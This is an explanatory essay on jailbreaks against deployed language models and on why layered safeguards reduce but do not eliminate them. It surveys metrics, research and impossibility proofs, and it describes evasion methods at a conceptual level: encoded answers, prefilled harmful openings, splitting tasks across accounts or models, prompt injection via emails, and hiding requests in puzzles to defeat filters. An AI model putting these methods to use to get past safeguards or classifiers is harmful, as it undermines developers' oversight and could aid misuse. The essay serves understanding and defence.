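# Why defences against jailbreaks reduce attacks on deployed language models but do not eliminate them

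## What a jailbreak is, and how preventing attacks differs from resisting them

Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that continue text. The companies that build these models limit what the models may help with, prohibiting tasks such as writing malware or producing biological weapons. Safeguards are all the measures that enforce those limits on a deployed model. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get the model to produce something the safeguards are meant to block.

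Users of ChatGPT began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after its release in late 2022. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested such attacks on models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already updated to resist them. Safeguards have improved a good deal since then, but testers still get past them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that checks models for dangerous behaviour, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

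### How a safeguarded model handles a request

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The process then repeats with the longer text. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

Those probabilities come from training. Pretraining on an enormous body of text enables the model to continue almost any kind of writing, including writing about explosives and viruses. Further training makes it follow instructions. Safety training makes it likely, but not certain, to refuse harmful requests, and leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in place. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes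 that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals from these models.

Developers who keep a model's weights on their own servers can add more layers of defence. For example, a user might ask Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion.

Access rules determine which model the user can reach. Our user has an ordinary account and gets Fable 5. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, but at launch it gave that version only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model, also distinguishes between accounts and sets out a stricter refusal boundary for those the company assesses as higher risk.

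A classifier then checks the request. It is a separate, usually smaller model that blocks inputs or outputs it flags as harmful. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not catch puts ransomware under "prohibited use". If the classifier flags the request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice.

The user may word the request so that the classifier misses it. The model will then most likely refuse because of its safety training. If it starts writing the program anyway, a classifier that checks outputs can still stop it. In one of its newer designs, Anthropic merged the input and output checks into a single classifier that checks the request and the response together, because some answers look harmless without the question.

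Monitoring comes last, after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, which no check on a single exchange would reveal. Its safeguards plan of May 2025, described in the company's report on that deployment, also lists a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report jailbreaks), threat intelligence and rapid response. These measures cannot take back ransomware the model has already written, but they let the company close the account and train a classifier on the method that worked.

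Security engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. An attacker who gets past one safeguard may still be stopped by another. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this as the strategy developers are adopting.

A classifier that misses very few harmful requests will also block harmless ones, and Anthropic chose to block too many requests rather than too few. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block on purpose. This margin is much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

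### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the reach of an attack

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. In their set-up, the attacker has only a chat window and cannot see the weights or the training data, but can revise P′ in response to earlier replies. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence it faces.

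In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break the developer's rules. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. If the model follows them, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox can end up forwarding private files to a stranger. A safeguard that only checks for harmful requests from users will not detect this attack, because the user's request is harmless.

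Sources use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* credits the security researcher Simon Willison with drawing the distinction in 2024, and Real Python's *jailbreak* entry distinguishes the two by what the attack targets rather than how it arrives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, classifies a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection and calls the third-party kind "indirect". Only the indirect kind is a prompt injection in the sense above.

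Jailbreaks also vary in scope. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led it to suspend Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 was narrow. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests models, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests.

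A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI worries less about a single answer about biology getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help at several stages. A universal jailbreak could supply that help. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore scores breadth along with three other factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

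### Prevention and robustness

Prevention is the goal that no jailbreak succeeds. Robustness is a matter of degree: how rare, costly and limited the successful ones are.

Suppose a service faces 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month and stops 9,000 of them. After a year of work, it stops 9,990. Successful attacks have fallen from 1,000 a month to 10, a hundredfold gain in robustness, but the service still fails the standard of prevention because some attacks succeed. Whether the remaining ten are tolerable depends on what the attackers obtain, since ten abusive poems are a nuisance but even one working design for a pathogen might be a catastrophe.

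The UK AI Security Institute tried to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a vulnerability that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new attack. The second system's defences made a jailbreak harder to develop, but both tests ended in a universal jailbreak, and the two attacks performed about equally well.

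FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars instead of hours. In 2026 it ran an automated toolkit of known attack components against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, it estimated $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. They caution that this does not guarantee safety, because a skilled attacker who learns from each attempt could do better than the toolkit.

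That caveat applies to testing in general. No number of failed attacks can show that a developer has prevented jailbreaks, because the next input might work, and one success is enough to show that prevention has failed. A developer could prevent every jailbreak by refusing all requests, but nobody would want the product. Anthropic does not claim prevention for Fable 5. It wrote at the launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

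### What an attack success rate measures

Most published figures on jailbreaks are attack success rates. The phrase suggests the share of attacks that succeed, and some researchers do use it that way. More often, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it is the share of the attacker's goals that some attack achieved. The tester takes a list of harmful requests, allows up to K attempts at each, and has a judge (a person or a program) mark every response:

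attack success rate = requests with at least one success in K attempts ÷ requests tested

An attack's success rate therefore depends on K, the number of tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method could choose from 392 responses to each request, while the rival had one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

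An attacker may not need a jailbreak method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old open model. The success rate rose from zero with one response per request to 50% with 100 responses per request, according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

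The second figure was 100% under a cruder judge, which searched for stock phrases of refusal and counted any response without them as a success. The choice of judge mattered even more for one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on three models. Its success rate was 96.0% by the phrase search and 2.7% by the judge model. Many of the "successes" contained nothing harmful. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only restated the request.

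The choice of test requests can also make results misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found that they included a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set with no jailbreak at all, which reflects the choice of prompts more than the models. A list can also make models look safer than they are. Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes models that look very robust in the developer's own report, but within days of release people post toxic outputs online. The developer had worked on defending a subset of requests, and the public tried others.

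Even a single system card can contain figures that seem to conflict. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, counted per query. The same card reports a test with Gray Swan, an outside security firm, that used a different set of attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated attack success rate in that test was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think the problem nearly solved and miss a possible reason not to give the model access to an inbox.

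Similar caution applies to OpenAI's jailbreak figures. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that attacker models wrote the system card's fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. The system card's jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers and other production safeguards, so they measure one layer of the system.

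### Four views of what defenders can achieve

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to aim for. Their positions fall into four broad views:

- Jailbreaks cannot be eliminated, because any model that remains useful will have some input that gets past its safeguards.
- Developers can make safeguards strong enough that successful attacks become too rare, costly and limited to cause unacceptable harm.
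- Developers should assume breach, which means designing the whole system to limit, detect and repair the damage when an attack succeeds.
- Developers should withhold a model from general release when even one successful jailbreak could do more harm than society can accept.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Anthropic accepts the first and relies largely on the second for its public releases. Limiting Mythos 5 to a short list of approved users is partly in line with the fourth.

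The views differ on four questions of fact. The first is how likely a defence with a small failure rate is to fail when attackers can try thousands of times, and whether monitoring stops them before they succeed. The second is whether each improvement demands more resources from the attacker than from the defender, which would make strong safeguards much more worthwhile. The third is whether an input that fools one layer of defence tends to fool the others, since layers multiply an attacker's difficulties only if it does not. The fourth is whether the loss can be undone. A company cannot recall a weapon design or a stolen copy of the model's weights, even if it can patch the classifier and close the attacker's account.

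## The argument that jailbreaks cannot be eliminated

The claim that no developer can eliminate jailbreaks rests on experiments and mathematical proofs. The experiments show that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place, though most used models that are now old. The proofs show that, under certain assumptions, some successful attack must exist. Newer models do not make the proofs outdated in the same way, but a deployed system may not meet their assumptions.

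### Safety training changes probabilities

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the abilities from pretraining in place, so the old behaviour can return. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly this can happen. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of their test requests, and trained it further on 100 harmful questions with answers. After six weight updates, it gave harmful answers to 87.9% of the requests. The test covered eleven categories of harm, and 100 examples cannot teach a model much about all of them, so most of the ability must have survived safety training.

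A chat user cannot retrain the model, but Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why prompts alone may still elicit the leftover ability.

Wei and colleagues attribute some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or producing an implausible continuation. The model then sometimes complies. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data will not solve this, because the trade-off is part of the training objective. For example, the method on which OpenAI based GPT-4's training penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained version.

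The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer questions in a rare format even though its safety training never included a refusal in that format. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-4 understood requests in a common text encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make sense of, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones.

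Wei and colleagues tested both ideas in 2023 on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. For each of 32 harmful requests, drawn mainly from the companies' own safety tests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The researchers then tried their three best attacks on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 had refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still worked.

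These results support the two explanations but do not prove them, because the researchers could not look inside the models. But when they removed the feature that created the conflict between objectives, two of the attacks on GPT-4 mostly or entirely stopped working. The researchers did not score the answers for accuracy.

A defender can reply that both failures come from a particular way of training, which developers can change by adding unusual formats to safety training. They can also put a classifier in front of the model. Wei and colleagues answer that each new model brings new abilities, and the developer has to find the gaps before attackers do. A classifier will miss attacks written in a format that the main model can read but the classifier cannot. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is a good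 argument that the work of defending models never ends, but it does not show that the remaining gaps must be easy to find. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a harmful answer:

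P(answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Suppose that before safety training the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.9, so the model gives the harmful answer 45% of the time. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the harmful answer only 0.09% of the time and looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets the model past the first token, the chance of the full answer is still 90%.

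Real models show a milder version of this. Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the versions that had only been pretrained. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, supplying the opening words of a refusal to the Llama 2 version without safety training. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. A model can therefore look safe simply because it has learned to begin its answers with the words of a refusal.

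The training process helps explain the pattern. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model writes. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer that the scoring could penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the weakness to training signals that fade later in the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the model learns little from them.

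Qi and colleagues then tried to repair Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Testers supply 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
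| Testers supply 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text that defeats the refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair reduced quality only slightly, with the model's win rate against a fixed reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attack success rates fell sharply for attacks that directly exploit the opening words and less for the automated search, but none fell to zero.

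Later work has extended safety training beyond the start of the response. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still differs between harmful and harmless answers far into a response, even when the model keeps writing, and that a defence can detect this difference. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the conversation and reach an explicit decision before it responds, so that safety no longer depends on the opening words of a refusal.

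Safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer, but this flaw can be partly remedied and is not a permanent property of language models. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow. Deeper training at the start of an answer would not stop every attack either. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that an attack can also turn a response harmful from the middle.

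### How a prompt can revive a rare behaviour

A developer might hope to keep reducing the probability of harmful behaviour until it no longer matters. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under their assumptions, a small probability is not enough. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

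P(text) = a × P_bad(text) + (1 − a) × P_good(text)

The weight a is the bad component's share before any prompt. The model's training data came from many sources, some worse than others, and one can sort their influence into two groups even if the model does not contain two separate parts.

A prompt changes the weights. Some sentences are more typical of the bad component than of the good one, and by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, such sentences shift the odds towards the bad component:

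odds after the prompt = a ÷ (1 − a) × P_bad(prompt) ÷ P_good(prompt)

If a is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one, then each sentence doubles the odds in favour of the bad component. Ten sentences multiply the odds by 1,024, to about one in a thousand. Twenty multiply them by 1,048,576, which makes them roughly even. After thirty, the bad component is about a thousand times as likely as the good one to be producing the next sentence.

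Now suppose the developer makes the model a thousand times safer, with a at one in a billion. The attacker reaches even odds with thirty sentences instead of twenty. The theorem puts this in general form. A prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad component exists, with a length of

(1/β) × (log 1/a + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

where β is the least that a sentence typical of the bad component adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds, and ε is how close the model's behaviour comes to that of the bad component. In the example, β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/a.

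Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer places standing instructions ahead of the user's text, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer samples n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra (log n)/β sentences, or about ten in the example when n = 1,000. In a conversation, the model's refusals make good behaviour more likely again, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

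They checked the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's writing as the prompt. The behaviours were mild, such as being disagreeable. Their fitted values predicted that the model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, close to what they observed. For the Llama models, β was typically 5 to 20, so each sentence raised the odds at least 150-fold, far more than the doubling in the example.

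#### What the theorem leaves open

One objection is that a positive probability of failure may be too small to matter. A thief who guesses at random has a positive probability of hitting on any password, yet passwords are still useful. A password of 12 random characters from a standard keyboard has about 5 × 10²³ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 15 million years. The shortness of Wolf's prompts does not answer this objection, because passwords are short too. Passwords are secure because they are hard to find, and a bound on the length of a prompt does not establish how hard the prompt is to find.

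In the mixture model, though, finding a jailbreak is easier than guessing a password, because every well-chosen sentence brings the attacker closer, while a wrong password gives no hint of how close it was. Wolf and colleagues also prove, with one further assumption, that most sufficiently long texts from the bad component will work, so the attacker does not have to find one particular prompt. In their experiment, an imperfect copy of that component was good enough. It is unclear how much this helps an attacker against a current commercial model, since the experiment used an open model from 2023 and behaviours far less guarded than weapons design.

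The theorem's conclusion may also not hold if defenders can make one of its assumptions false. It assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. Training the model to refuse in the middle of hostile text might break the second assumption. The theorem also assumes that the model has fixed weights and no classifier around it. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, although a limit of a few sentences would rule out most serious uses of the product.

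The estimated β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the pretrained one. The paper conjectures that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to call up with a prompt, because it sharpens the contrast between bad and good behaviour.

#### Two related proofs

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different premises. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information the user wants, and a query, which is the wording around it, and assume that an attacker can change only the query. They prove that some successful wording must exist if safety training does not eliminate the harmful explanations the model learned in pretraining. The evidence from retraining and sampling suggests that this condition holds for the models researchers have examined, but the proof would not apply if a method truly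 removed the knowledge. The paper also proposes a change to the training objective that improved safety on two sets of jailbreak tests without extra training computation, so models can be made more robust even if jailbreaks cannot be eliminated.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) examines the conflict between safety and usefulness by setting one exact target for how a model should treat harmful inputs and a different one for benign inputs. It then assumes that the function describing the model is so smooth that its values on any small region fix its values everywhere in the connected space around it. A model that hits the safety target exactly on harmful inputs must then follow the same target on benign ones, so it misses the usefulness target. Because the proof requires an exact match, it does not rule out a model that comes very close to both targets, which is all a defender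 aiming for robustness needs.

### Why filters cannot verify every meaning

Developers also use filters to check a model's inputs and outputs. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) asked whether any filter can reliably determine what those inputs and outputs mean.

The argument begins with computer programs, since models write them. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. No filter can therefore sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) proves a similar result about the claim that a program never does a prohibited thing, whatever its input and however long it runs. This gives a formal basis to the earlier point that failed attacks cannot prove that a defence prevents jailbreaks.

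Results of this kind are less damaging than they sound. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) points out that, with enough computing power, an exhaustive search could settle whether a model can produce a jailbroken response. Such a search is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token responses.

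A better reply is that a defender does not need to classify every program. A filter can block whatever it cannot verify as harmless, though it will also block much that is harmless. Engineers can also prove that a particular program is safe, even though no method works for all programs. For a chat model, however, they would first need a precise definition of harm. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser says in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* that "human values seem to be a moving target".

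#### Disguised answers

Glukhov and colleagues' next argument does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code and that the user knows how to decode it. A filter that reads only the output cannot determine which code the user has, if any. For any output that the rules permit, such as a soup recipe, some code turns a forbidden text into that output. If the rules forbid a text because of its meaning, they should also forbid the recipe, because this user might recover the forbidden text from it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted output, so a consistent rule about meaning must permit everything or nothing.

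The argument's weak point is that the user has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads the request may detect this. Some developers already check the request and the response together. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such a filter, but they respond that judging a request to follow complicated instructions leads back to the problem of predicting what a program will do. A cautious developer can still refuse any request the filter cannot interpret, so the argument does not prove that the defence must fail, although these refusals make the model less useful.

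#### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues observe that a forbidden text consists of pieces arranged according to some structure. Each piece may be harmless and have honest uses. An attacker can ask for the pieces in separate conversations, perhaps without needing to disguise anything, and assemble them afterwards. A filter that judges one exchange at a time could therefore judge every exchange correctly and still not prevent the attacker from obtaining the text. Even if a filter permits only two different outputs, an attacker can still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided that the model cooperates and nothing blocks the requests.

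The attacker usually has to know how the parts fit together, which limits the harm. Every model will print the letters of the alphabet, and every forbidden text consists of letters, but someone who could arrange them correctly would already have the text. The danger is greatest when the attacker understands the overall plan but lacks the skill to carry out some of its parts. Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk needs judging case by case.

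*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studied attackers who split a task between a strong, safety-trained model and a weaker one that refuses nothing. They got more help than they would have with earlier methods and evaded detectors that examine one prompt at a time. Defences that track a user's requests over time showed promise in catching these attackers.

Such tracking works only if the provider knows which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examined attackers who spread their requests over accounts that the provider cannot link. If the defence keeps a separate history for each account, each history contains only a fragment of the plan. Pooling everyone's requests can group unrelated users together, because similar requests alone do not show that the people sending them are sharing answers.

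The paper describes these conclusions as conditional, and the condition matters in practice. A provider that makes new accounts expensive, or verifies who its customers are, has information that the attackers in this study kept from it. But it still does not see how people use the answers outside the service.

Glukhov and colleagues describe one remaining way to get a guarantee, a system that accepts and returns only texts from an approved list. A bank could build an assistant that picks from 200 prepared replies, and no prompt would make it write malware. The developer would still have to check whether the replies could be combined into something harmful. The system would also amount to a large lookup table, without most of what people want from a language model.

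### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most filters are much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter would add cost and delay. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves a limit on prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model and have no access to its weights. For some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

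The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computing. In the original version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The creator knows the two primes whose product is n, which gives them a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do about t squarings in sequence, and that extra processors do not speed this up.

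In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like a string of random numbers. The attacker uses these numbers in place of the random ones that would normally determine the wording of an innocent prompt, so the result reads like any other prompt. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request, but the filter does not. A filter that could still tell the prompt from an innocent one would contradict the assumption about puzzles. The filter therefore has to let the attack through or block innocent users as well.

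This proof would fail if someone found a fast way to open time-lock puzzles. Quantum computers would break the original puzzles, but cryptographers have built others on problems that may resist them. The assumption that no fast method exists is respectable by the standards of cryptography, and most doubts about the theorem's relevance concern other issues.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The proof shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, so Quanta's headline claim that AI protections "always" have holes goes further than the theorem. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the instructions inside. No developer would build this on purpose. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues admit that the model may be contrived.

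Ball and colleagues defend the construction in two ways. They argue that if a regulator or another outside party wants a filter that works on any model without access to its weights, a single counterexample shows that no such filter exists. They also point out that weaknesses people regarded as theoretical edge cases have led to real losses. In 2016 an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

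Experiments give the idea some support. Ball and colleagues tested two small open filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took a small amount of computation, Llama Guard 2's figure rose to between 66% and 88%, depending on the method, and ShieldGemma's reached 92% at most. Quanta Magazine reports that another group, led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, used a related attack to get forbidden answers from commercial chat products, including DeepSeek, Grok and Google's Gemini.

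These attacks do not test the theorem directly, because they used simple disguises rather than time-lock puzzles, and a better-trained filter could learn to recognise those disguises. They do show that attackers can exploit a gap in ability between filter and model today.

The size of the gap in computation also matters. Ball and colleagues define it as t steps for the model against tᵉ for the filter, where e lies between 0 and 1. If e were one half, a model that runs for a trillion steps could hide a request from any filter limited to a million. A filter that used a tenth as many steps as the model would fall outside that guarantee. The paper concludes that safety must receive at least as much computation as capability, but the theorem supports a weaker claim, that a filter using vastly less computation than the model cannot be relied on for every model.

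Checking the output does not fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an output filter can fail even when it is more powerful than the model. The theorem applies to harm that appears only after someone has used the answer, and that neither the model nor the filter can work out in advance. Their example is a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. They grant that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text. Readable instructions for a known weapon are much closer to that easy case than the business plan is.

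#### A filter as strong as the model

The defender's most direct response is to use a filter with as much computing power as the model, in which case the main theorem no longer applies. The 2025 version of the paper raises the problem of how the developer would align a filter that powerful. It also gives two theorems that hold against much slower and more powerful filters, but both assume that the model actively cooperates with the attacker. That assumption might fit a model in which someone has planted a hidden trigger, but it does not fit an ordinary jailbreak, in which the developer has trained the model to refuse.

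The question about aligning the filter is a serious one, but it does not prove that jailbreaks cannot be eliminated. A filter has a narrower job than the model because it only has to classify text and never has to write the dangerous answer. An attacker also has to get past both the filter and the model with the same input, which is harder if they have different weaknesses.

A developer can also avoid much of the computation by reading the model's internal state, which the model has already produced. A filter could use, for example, the signal that *Any-Depth Alignment* found deep inside harmful responses. Ball and colleagues prove their theorems for filters without access to the internal state, and they recommend that auditors have that access. But a filter that uses internal signals is still a trained classifier, and Glukhov and colleagues expect it, like any other machine-learning system,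 to make errors that attackers can exploit.

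## The argument that safeguards can be made strong enough

Most people who think safeguards can be strong enough accept that some jailbreak will always exist. They care more about who can find it, how long the search takes and how much help the attacker gets from it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) targeted universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. They add that a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed and reliably correct answers, because a novice cannot tell a good protocol from a bad one.

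To show how a partial jailbreak falls short, the paper considers a process of N sequential steps. Based on the results of its most successful tester, it assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6ᴺ, which is 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The paper presents this as an illustration, not an estimate. The assumption of independence favours the defender, because an attacker who finds an approach that works on one step will try it on the next, and can return to a step that failed.

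### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A constitution, in this method, is a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's example is that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Developers turn the rules into a working filter in four steps:

1. They write the constitution, with harmless categories (explaining high-school chemistry) as well as harmful ones (purifying restricted chemicals). The harmless categories are essential for keeping down wrongful refusals.
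2. A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers train two classifiers on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless requests.

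If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data, without collecting examples by hand.

The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. Its training data includes prompts that try to set up a private code between user and model, because an output filter could not read the coded answer. This partly addresses Glukhov and colleagues' argument about disguised answers.

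The output classifier has a harder job, because chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Each training example has a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and training penalises wrong estimates at every position:

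loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all positions T of error(y, P(harmful | first T tokens))

The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier competent at reading text while it learns the new task. During training, the developers gradually replace the estimate at each position with the highest estimate up to that point in the text. This matches how the deployed filter works, since a single high estimate permanently stops the answer.

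### Two months of attacks, then a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to a bug bounty, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants knew the system's architecture and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

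None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions by that standard. When the researchers required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a bug outside the classifiers. The bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

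The prototype was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The researchers then built a cheaper, more lenient version with a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests, 4.4% of jailbreak prompts succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against safety training alone. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

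These two results come from different versions of the system. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with the lower refusal rate had faced only automated attacks.

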